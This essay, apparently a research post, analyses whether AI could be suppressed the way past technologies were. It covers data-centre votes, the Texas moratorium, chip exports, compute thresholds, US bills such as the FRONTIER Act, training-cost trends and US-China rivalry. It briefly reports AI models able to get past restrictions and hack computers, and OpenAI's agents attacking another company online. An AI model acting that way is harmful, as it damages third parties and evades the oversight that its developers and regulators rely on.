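England was the first country to spin cotton by machine on a large scale, and Parliament tried to keep that advantage. From the 1770s it banned the export of textile machinery and plans, and older laws already forbade skilled workers to emigrate. The technology soon spread abroad anyway. By 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had opened a water-powered cotton mill near Düsseldorf, using English methods and a smuggled machine. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained as an apprentice in an English mill, sailed to America without revealing his trade. He rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island largely from memory.

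Parliament let skilled workers emigrate in 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. By then other countries had textile industries of their own, and English machine makers wanted to sell to them.

The ban may have slowed foreign competitors by some years, but it came nowhere near stopping the technology. Unlike the other laws discussed here, it was passed by a Parliament that wanted England to use the machines as much as possible, so the knowledge kept growing and more workers learned it every year. Any foreign mill owner who obtained that knowledge could become rich.

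### What the suppressed technologies have in common

The technologies that people held back most successfully were frightening and usually had acceptable substitutes, and few people lost much money by giving them up.

| Technology | What people feared | What they could use instead | Who would have gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Meltdowns and radiation | Coal, and later gas | The public, through cleaner air |
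| Geoengineering | Damage to the climate | Emission cuts and adaptation | Many countries at once |
| Challenge trials | Harm to volunteers | Ordinary vaccine trials | Patients, more than drug companies |
| Inherited gene editing | Errors passed to children | Embryo screening | A small number of families |
| Modified crops in Europe | Unfamiliar food | Ordinary crops and imported feed | Farmers and seed companies |
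| Textile machinery outside England | Little, except among hand workers | Much slower hand spinning | Any owner of a mill |

Fear lasts longer when opponents can point to a memorable disaster. Critics of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom thank them for approving something useful or blame them for refusing it.

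Nuclear power was also vulnerable because only a few companies could build reactors and each project took years at a fixed site, which gave opponents many chances to stop it. Under the licensing system of the time, they could object before construction and again after the plant was finished. State and local governments kept the completed Shoreham plant in New York from opening, partly by refusing to take part in emergency planning. Long projects at fixed sites are easier to suppress, but challenge trials and seeds were suppressed too, even though the trials are short and seeds are easy to move.

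AI Impacts considers the lack of a large private gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Drug companies, for instance, could have saved many lives by finishing a Covid vaccine sooner, but they might not have earned much more from it. If nobody had a strong reason to fight the restrictions, the cases provide little evidence of what happens when somebody does.

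These examples also can't show how often suppression happens. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects technologies that people had an incentive to pursue and didn't, so every entry was held back in some way. A fair estimate would start with technologies that frightened people when they were new, whatever happened to them later. That list would include in vitro fertilisation, which many people condemned in the 1970s and which is now routine.

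In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules in 1976, with an advisory committee to oversee the work, and began to relax them within a few years. By 1982 American patients could use insulin made by modified bacteria. This history is a counterexample to Hanson's claim that such committees never let a big change through.

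## Where law can stop AI, from data centres to everyday use

To sell an advanced AI model, a developer needs land and electricity for a data centre, chips, months of training, and customers who are free to use the model. Governments can intervene at any of these points. Most AI laws now in force either require developers to publish safety plans or restrict particular uses. The rules that would stop companies from building more powerful AI are nearly all bills or campaign promises, except for a growing number of local limits on data centres.

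### Land and power

Data centres are the easiest part of AI to stop because they are too large to hide and can't open without permits and a source of power. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the largest set of such votes so far. They chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review.

Just over half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. A Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Milder measures included advisory ones in Illinois and short pauses elsewhere, such as one of 180 days. The one exception to the trend was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial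 projects.

A cap of 25 megawatts allows an ordinary data centre but not the giant campuses that AI companies are building. But if each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site can still run about 18,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, they would do 10^25 operations in about 16 days, enough to train a model that European law presumes to carry "systemic risk".

Most voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land, and little about catastrophe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* reports another exit poll, in which 76% opposed a new data centre in their own community. Someone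 who objects to the noise may not mind the same data centre two states away, and a developer might win over someone who objects to the bills by paying for its own power plant.

State law also often protects approved projects from new rules, a protection that half-built nuclear plants did not have. The new limits may even help companies that already own data centres, which National Law Review predicts will face less competition and charge higher rents.

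Texas matters far more than any of these towns. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's grid and ordered an audit of the industry. Developers were asking to connect more than 400 gigawatts of projects, roughly enough to power the US South, though they often request more than they build. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits until the audit ended. The agency kept issuing some, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026).

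Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office on 19 January 2027. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports that she has promised to block all data centre approvals until the legislature passes rules on the centres' power and water use, their tax breaks and residents' say in each project. She does not want to drive the industry out, and said in The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) that Texas could work well with Elon Musk's companies on her administration's terms.

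Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) explains that Hinojosa can largely extend Abbott's pause on her own authority, but ending tax breaks or giving communities more control will probably need votes from the Republican state Senate. Republicans who want construction to resume therefore have a reason to agree to some protections. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for only 140 days every two years, so if the two sides don't agree in 2027, the pause could last until 2029 unless the governor called a special session or backed down.

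Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres, with about 25% in Texas alone. If those states blocked all of it and nobody rebuilt it elsewhere, the country would fall about ten months behind a plan to double capacity every year, or about 21 months behind a plan to double it every two years. These are long delays for a company that has borrowed billions, but to suppress AI, the restrictions would have to spread to most of the country and last much longer.

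Texas already limits data centres in a different way. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* describes a 2025 law that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Lawmakers passed it because more than 200 people had died after a winter storm in 2021. Such a law makes a data centre slightly less reliable, and some owners will respond by building their own generators.

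The strictest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of every data centre used for AI at scale. It would also cover any other site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very power-hungry racks of servers. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that:

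- require federal approval of AI products before release
- put policies in place to prevent AI from displacing workers
- share AI companies' wealth with the public
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- give communities the power to reject a data centre

At least one of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Congress has passed nothing like most of them, so the moratorium could easily last for many years. Existing data centres could keep running in the meantime, but if replacing old chips with better ones counted as upgrading, American companies would be stuck with roughly the computing power they have now.

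### Chips

Chips are a good place to control AI because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. These controls affect which countries can build AI more than how much AI the world builds, because chips that can't be sold to China can be sold to American buyers instead.

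Congress may tighten export controls before the new members arrive in January, according to Crowell & Moring. It could do so through the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), a bipartisan bill on exports to "high-risk actors" that has been in a Senate committee since April. No American law limits how many AI chips a company may buy within the United States.

Sanders's moratorium bill has a much broader export rule. It would ban American exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those the bill calls on Congress to pass. No country has such laws, so the ban would initially apply worldwide. Chip companies could then sell very little AI hardware abroad and would have no new data centres to supply at home. Together, the moratorium and the export ban would restrict AI more severely than anything else now before Congress. Countries that make their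 own chips could still use them.

### Training

A law against dangerous models needs a way to decide in advance which models it covers. Many lawmakers have chosen training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and large amounts are hard to hide. The table shows the main thresholds.

| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Status | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
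| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | The developer must notify the EU, test the model and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill | The developer must publish a report on each model and report serious incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Bill | The developer must comply with a federal testing programme before release |
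| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Bill | Training stops until a new federal department has written safety rules |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the lower threshold of 10^25 covers models of that size and the higher one of 10^26 doesn't. At Erdil and Besiroglu's price of one dollar for 2 × 10^18 operations, reaching the lower threshold costs $5 million and reaching the higher one costs $50 million. Under either threshold, nearly all ordinary businesses that use AI fall outside the rules.

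A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to do more with less training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count fine-tuning as well as the original training, but it would not let the regulator lower the threshold, only raise it. If a model below the threshold became dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Under the House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After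 the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause is meant to be temporary, but it could last much longer than its supporters expect. It would continue if Congress didn't fund the department or the president didn't choose its senior officials. The ban on modifying models could also cause safety problems, because a company might not be allowed to train a released model to resist a new way around its safeguards.

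The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, used a wider definition that included AI that only matched people across a broad range of tasks. By the time they unveiled the bill, that threshold had risen to exceeding people in most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

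However, the bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw today's leading models. The traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get past restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that current models could do both. Nobody could legally develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside one company. People who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

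Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its reading of this clause is hard to dispute. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network. The sponsors may not want to ban these models completely. Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and under the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But hacking and AI research both depend on programming skill, so a model without those capabilities would probably be much less useful.

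Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. The effect of such a law would depend almost entirely on how it defined the term. OpenAI uses the term broadly, and a law that did the same could stop AI companies from using coding agents to develop their next models. Under Anthropic's narrow definition, those agents could remain legal as long as people directed the work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

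### Release

No American law requires developers to get the government's permission before they release a model. In June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release could slip by more than 30 days, because the public usually gets a model after those partners do.

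The order adds that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create one, and the Commerce Department still used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later that month. The American government therefore doesn't need a licensing system to stop a model, at least for a few weeks.

The FRONTIER Act would give such powers a clearer legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, and it has support from both parties. Its rules would be stricter for bigger companies, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years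 would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk would have to involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it. A developer that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

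This power could stop a dangerous model before it left the company that trained it, which rules on products can't do. It would also limit the government, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only through this power. Officials who wanted to repeat June's shutdown on those grounds would have to follow the new procedure.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work that one small office would have to do, including writing the rules, licensing the independent organisations and reviewing incident reports. With too few staff, companies could keep releasing models with less supervision under the FRONTIER Act, but would have to keep waiting under the other main bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

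A third bill comes closer to licensing. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers would have to comply with before deploying a model above the threshold. The programme would also advise Congress on what to do if superintelligence seemed likely, and the text on Congress.wiki includes nationalisation among the options. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

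States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission to train or release a model. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties of this kind, so it could leave AI companies with fewer rules in some states than they would otherwise face.

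The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order a model off the European market. The company would then lose many customers, but it could still train and use the model elsewhere.

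China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer chatbots to the Chinese public. The authorities pay particular attention to political content. Hundreds of services have registered since the rules took effect in 2023. A government can evidently require approval before release without suppressing AI, if officials want the industry to succeed.

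### Use and liability

Rules on use can keep AI out of a job even when anyone can buy a model that does it well. Reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration have delayed medical devices that use AI but have not kept AI out of hospitals, as the agency has authorised more than a thousand such devices. Illinois went further in 2025 by banning AI from conducting therapy, although therapists there may still use it for paperwork. The ban can stop a company from selling an AI therapist in Illinois, but it will do much less to stop lonely people from confiding in a general chatbot.

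The EU's AI Act already bans most software that claims to read pupils' emotions in schools. It classes software that marks exams, decides admissions or screens job applicants as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document how the systems work, manage the risks and make sure a person can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

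Some American rules on AI use also face federal opposition. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against AI that discriminates in decisions such as those about jobs and housing. When xAI sued to overturn it, the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side, as Pillsbury reports. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would leave states free to regulate how people and businesses use AI.

Together, rules on use could slow economic growth considerably, but they would have to cover a very large part of the economy to keep growth small. Even if law reserved a quarter of all tasks for people, output in the bottleneck model could still rise sevenfold at an elasticity of 0.3. Laws about therapists and exam marking cover far less than a quarter of all tasks.

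Liability restricts AI by making companies pay for the harm it causes. If an agent does $1 million of damage in one job out of 100,000, full liability adds an average of $10 to the cost of each job. A company could absorb that for a legal contract but not for a restaurant booking. Liability would remove the least valuable and most dangerous uses first. Liability is a poor defence against the largest disasters, because nobody could sue after human extinction, and in lesser disasters a company can't pay more than it owns.

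Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI companies, but courts have heard few cases about autonomous agents. In Europe, a new directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. In Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, but neither has passed. If enacted, they could make developers much more careful about giving agents internet access, especially if insurers began to charge more to cover it.

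### What suppression would take

The table sorts the main measures by their likely effect, assuming that officials enforce them as written.

| Measure | Status | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans and power caps on data centres | In force | Delay, since most projects can move |
| Texas moratorium | Promise, extending an existing pause | Delay of months, or a few years if the legislature deadlocks |
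| Developer rules in California, New York and the EU | Enacted | Some extra cost and an occasional delayed release |
| Rules for medicine, schools and hiring | Partly in force | Limits on particular uses |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Delay for individual models |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Bill | Suppression in the US if Congress never meets its conditions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Suppression of frontier models in the US |

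The laws now in force cause some delay and impose modest limits. No enacted American law caps how much computing a company may use for training or how capable its models may become. Rules have been removed as well as added. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A regulatory ratchet does not normally loosen like this, though the local data-centre bans could still become one if each new campus provoked another round of restrictions.

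If politicians do nothing, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse, as would the Department of Energy's testing programme, but the pauses in Sanders's two bills would stay in place until the government had done a great deal of work. Those pauses are therefore much more likely to turn into suppression, because a divided Congress often does nothing.

To suppress AI, a national limit on computing or training would have to last for decades, through several changes of government. It would have to cover models that companies use only internally, since otherwise research could continue out of public view. It would also need matching limits abroad or tight control of chips, or the work could move to other countries. Rules on how AI is used could not suppress it alone. Local votes could contribute by making data centres scarce, but they would need to spread to most places with enough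 land and power.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump will be president until January 2029. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse in early January, so Sanders, Casar and Obernolte will have to reintroduce theirs. Casar and Sanders wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on "day 1".

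A broad pause would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the pause, supporters would need two thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. They would therefore need dozens of Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted in September that Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

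Narrower laws are more likely to pass. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That exceeds the two thirds needed to override a veto, but the bill deals with who pays for data centres, which is much easier to agree on than whether to build them. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. The FRONTIER Act is the most plausible law for frontier models, since it combines audits and emergency powers, which appeal to Democrats, with a limit on state regulation, which appeals to Republicans. Trump might still veto it, because the audits and emergency powers go well beyond his voluntary scheme.

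A federal law that suppressed AI therefore looks very unlikely before 2029, unless a disaster changes many Republicans' minds. After that, much will depend on the next president. By September, several possible candidates for 2028 had already published plans to regulate AI. Until 2029, governors and local voters have more power than Congress to slow AI down, and Hinojosa can use hers as soon as she takes office.

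## What works against a lasting suppression of AI

A law that suppressed AI would have to stay in force for decades, and it would probably get harder to enforce every year. Training becomes cheaper, people can copy models, rival countries have reasons to cheat, and companies have a great deal of money at stake. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, although they think it may cause delay. Heninger, who thinks AI could be suppressed as nuclear power was, responds to most of their arguments.

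### Cheaper training

A limit on training compute works only while a dangerous model needs more computing than the limit allows. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better software halves the computing needed for a given result every nine months, and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Over ten years, the two together reduce the cost by a factor of

2^(120/9) × 2^(10/2.5) ≈ 10,300 × 16 ≈ 165,000

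A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $6,000. Governments can track the few companies able to spend $1 billion on a training run, but not everyone able to spend $6,000.

The nine-month figure has wide error margins. An earlier study of computer vision found that the computing needed halved every 16 months, which would leave the price at about $345,000. Recent estimates for language models are mostly faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Hardware has also sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*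 (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing each year since 2023.

One comparison measures the fall in training costs without most of the guesswork. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a slightly better model in three hours in January 2026 for about $73. The cost fell roughly 2.5-fold a year because of hardware and software improvements combined.

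The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $1 billion today.

| Assumption | Fall in cost each year | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improve at Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, software stands still | 1.3-fold | $62 million |
| The GPT-2 record continues | 2.5-fold | $105,000 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's rates for both | 3.3-fold | $6,000 |
| Software improves threefold a year, chips by 49% | 4.5-fold | $300 |
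| Software improves tenfold a year, chips by 49% | 15-fold | Less than one cent |

The fastest rates of decline in training costs can't last a decade, because a frontier model would then cost less than a cent to train. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the human brain shows how far costs could fall in principle. At their figure of 10^15 operations a second, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. That is a sixteenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and it would cost about $300,000 at their prices. AI software may never learn as efficiently as a child does, but if it did, every threshold now in law would be far too high to cover it.

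### Whether a ban would slow this progress

Heninger replies in his AI Impacts essay that the historical rates come from an industry with enormous funding. If governments stopped AI for a long time, investors and researchers would move to other industries, and he expects progress in software to "dramatically slow down". With no software progress, the billion-dollar run would still cost $62 million after ten years, and few people could spend that much on computing without attracting attention.

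Some of the evidence supports him. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested old and new methods at different scales and found that the newer ones help much more in large training runs. An earlier estimate put the gain from ten years of software progress at 22,000-fold, but at 10^16 operations, a tiny run by today's standards, it could be only 20-fold, less than hardware alone would give. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If much of software progress comes from a few old ideas that help more at larger scales, a cap on scale would stop much of it. However, the experiments stayed below about 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

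Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett quoted elsewhere) found evidence against Heninger's view. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 improvements used in two leading open models and estimates how much computing each took to develop. Half of them would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used a machine with less than a tenth of the power of a single H100.

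His estimates leave out failed experiments and later full-scale tests, so the inventors may have needed more computing than he counted. The computing needed for new improvements has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap would hurt more now than in 2017. But researchers short of computing would probably learn to use less.

The two papers are compatible. A few people with cheap hardware can invent something like the transformer, but getting the full benefit takes large training runs. A ban that covered only large runs would therefore slow progress without ending it. Heninger's reply also depends on talented people leaving the field, which neither paper tested. Such people would be more likely to leave if the law restricted research as well as computing.

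Ho thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, some of it generated by other models. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, and in an early example the copy kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the computing. People could keep using these methods under a ban that left today's models in use.

### Models that already exist

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone who has a copy can run it on a few. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives this difference as the main reason to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A company also makes many copies of a model while training it, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them have been deleted.

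The price of using a model also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming has dropped five- to tenfold a year. A ban imposed after a dangerous model had spread would therefore have to cover ordinary small computers as well as large data centres.

Peter Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing models because he assumes they aren't catastrophically dangerous. That assumption is doubtful because he counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a more dangerous successor, and Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research.

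### Rivalry between the United States and China

A common objection to any American ban is that China would overtake the United States, though at present that would take some time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. That is 5% of the 1.5 million at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and an expansion due in late December would raise the share to 7%. By early 2028 Huawei's site should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, while a Meta data centre should reach 3.7 million.

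Chips explain most of the gap. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei this year, according to Epoch AI, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch expects the memory advantage to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 and the advantage per gigabyte to grow to ninefold. These figures imply that Nvidia will still produce about a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

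But software progress shortens the delay that a large gap in computing causes. If software improves between threefold and tenfold a year, a site with a fourteenth of the computing can train an equally good model one to two and a half years later. The United States would probably lose its lead within a few years if it adopted a ban that China didn't join. Heninger's argument that crushed industries seldom reappear abroad has little force here, because China already has a large AI industry.

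The gap between the United States and China has mixed effects on the chances of an agreement. The United States has enough of a lead that it could pause while it negotiated, but it also has less reason to give up that advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China would gain from stopping a race that it is losing, but might refuse a deal that left it permanently behind.

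The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the agreement to hold regular talks in September. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, the plans include sharing methods for testing models before release and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told Trump at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

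Trump and Xi also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The talks make an agreement on accidents or weapons more likely, but nothing in them would limit how powerful a model either country may build.

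A real ban would need inspections. Peter Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors of an AI treaty would have to visit military data centres, and governments that expected a ban might hide chips in advance. Barnett thinks an agreement is easiest while two countries dominate AI and can each bring in their allies.

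American chip controls could help or hurt a lasting suppression of AI. They keep the most advanced chips in fewer places, where inspectors could find them. But Bessent says China wants to develop its own chips, so it is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy. If China succeeds, inspectors under a future treaty will have to watch a second supply chain.

### Money and votes

Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October, including some leases lasting up to 30 years. A ban would hurt these companies' shareholders and lenders, as well as the builders and power companies that expect the work, so all of them have a reason to fight it. The technologies that people held back in the past seldom had groups with this kind of financial stake in them.

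Large investments don't always protect an industry from political opposition, however, as America's abandoned nuclear reactors show. A ban that stopped only the training of more powerful models could also spare much of the AI investment, because companies could still earn money by running their existing models. Their share prices would probably still fall, since many investors are paying for abilities that AI doesn't have yet.

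The industry's money achieved little in the November elections. Technology companies and their allies outspent the campaigns for local data-centre limits by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group cited by Mother Jones, yet the industry lost almost every vote. Elon Musk gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, more than any individual had ever given in one American election cycle, but the Republicans lost both houses of Congress.

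The 100-to-1 figure comes from the winning side, and Musk had many aims besides protecting AI. Still, the votes are good evidence that advertising can't easily persuade people to accept a data centre nearby. They are weaker evidence about a national ban on training, which is a more technical issue and would affect electricity bills less. Companies can lobby a few dozen legislators privately on such issues. In California, technology companies provided at least 20% of all contributions to this year's state legislative races.

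Peter Barnett expects the industry's influence to grow, partly because companies could use their own models to persuade voters. He also worries that once hospitals, armies and ordinary people rely on AI, restricting it will take away something they already have. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse, unlike the companies' influence. At present, though, AI saves so little working time that most voters would lose little if its development stopped.

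### Nuclear weapons or nuclear power

Erdil and Besiroglu say AI regulation will probably resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal instead, but one that gave up advanced AI might miss out on an enormous increase in output and fall behind its enemies militarily. Governments therefore have strong reasons to develop AI and to evade any agreement against it. Arms control has had some success, but it has not stopped countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

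In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, at least for accidents. They argue that a government that lets businesses use unsafe AI will mostly harm its own people, so it has no reason to race other countries towards lower standards. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, which was held back by a backlash from local people who feared accidents. They add that talk of an AI race between the United States and China is about building models, and that neither country has rushed to deploy AI carelessly.

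The comparison with nuclear power fits the politics of 2026 well. People near data centres bear many of the costs while most of the profit goes elsewhere, and they have voted accordingly. The comparison fits AI agents less well, because a reactor accident mostly harms the surrounding region, while OpenAI's agents attacked another company over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI and deliberate attacks on other countries, where the comparison with nuclear weapons is most convincing.

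They don't expect a ban on powerful models to work either. They argue that the knowledge needed to train models is already widespread, that any government can afford to train them, and that enforcement would require "increasingly draconian measures" as training became cheaper. On this point they agree with Erdil and Besiroglu.

The comparison with weapons also offers some support for controls. Heninger counts about ten countries with nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and says that only the United States and France developed theirs independently. The most powerful bomb ever tested exploded in 1961. Controls have kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and may have limited the size of the weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of them. If AI followed the same path, most countries would have no frontier models of their own,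 but AI would not be suppressed, because the leading powers would have very advanced models.

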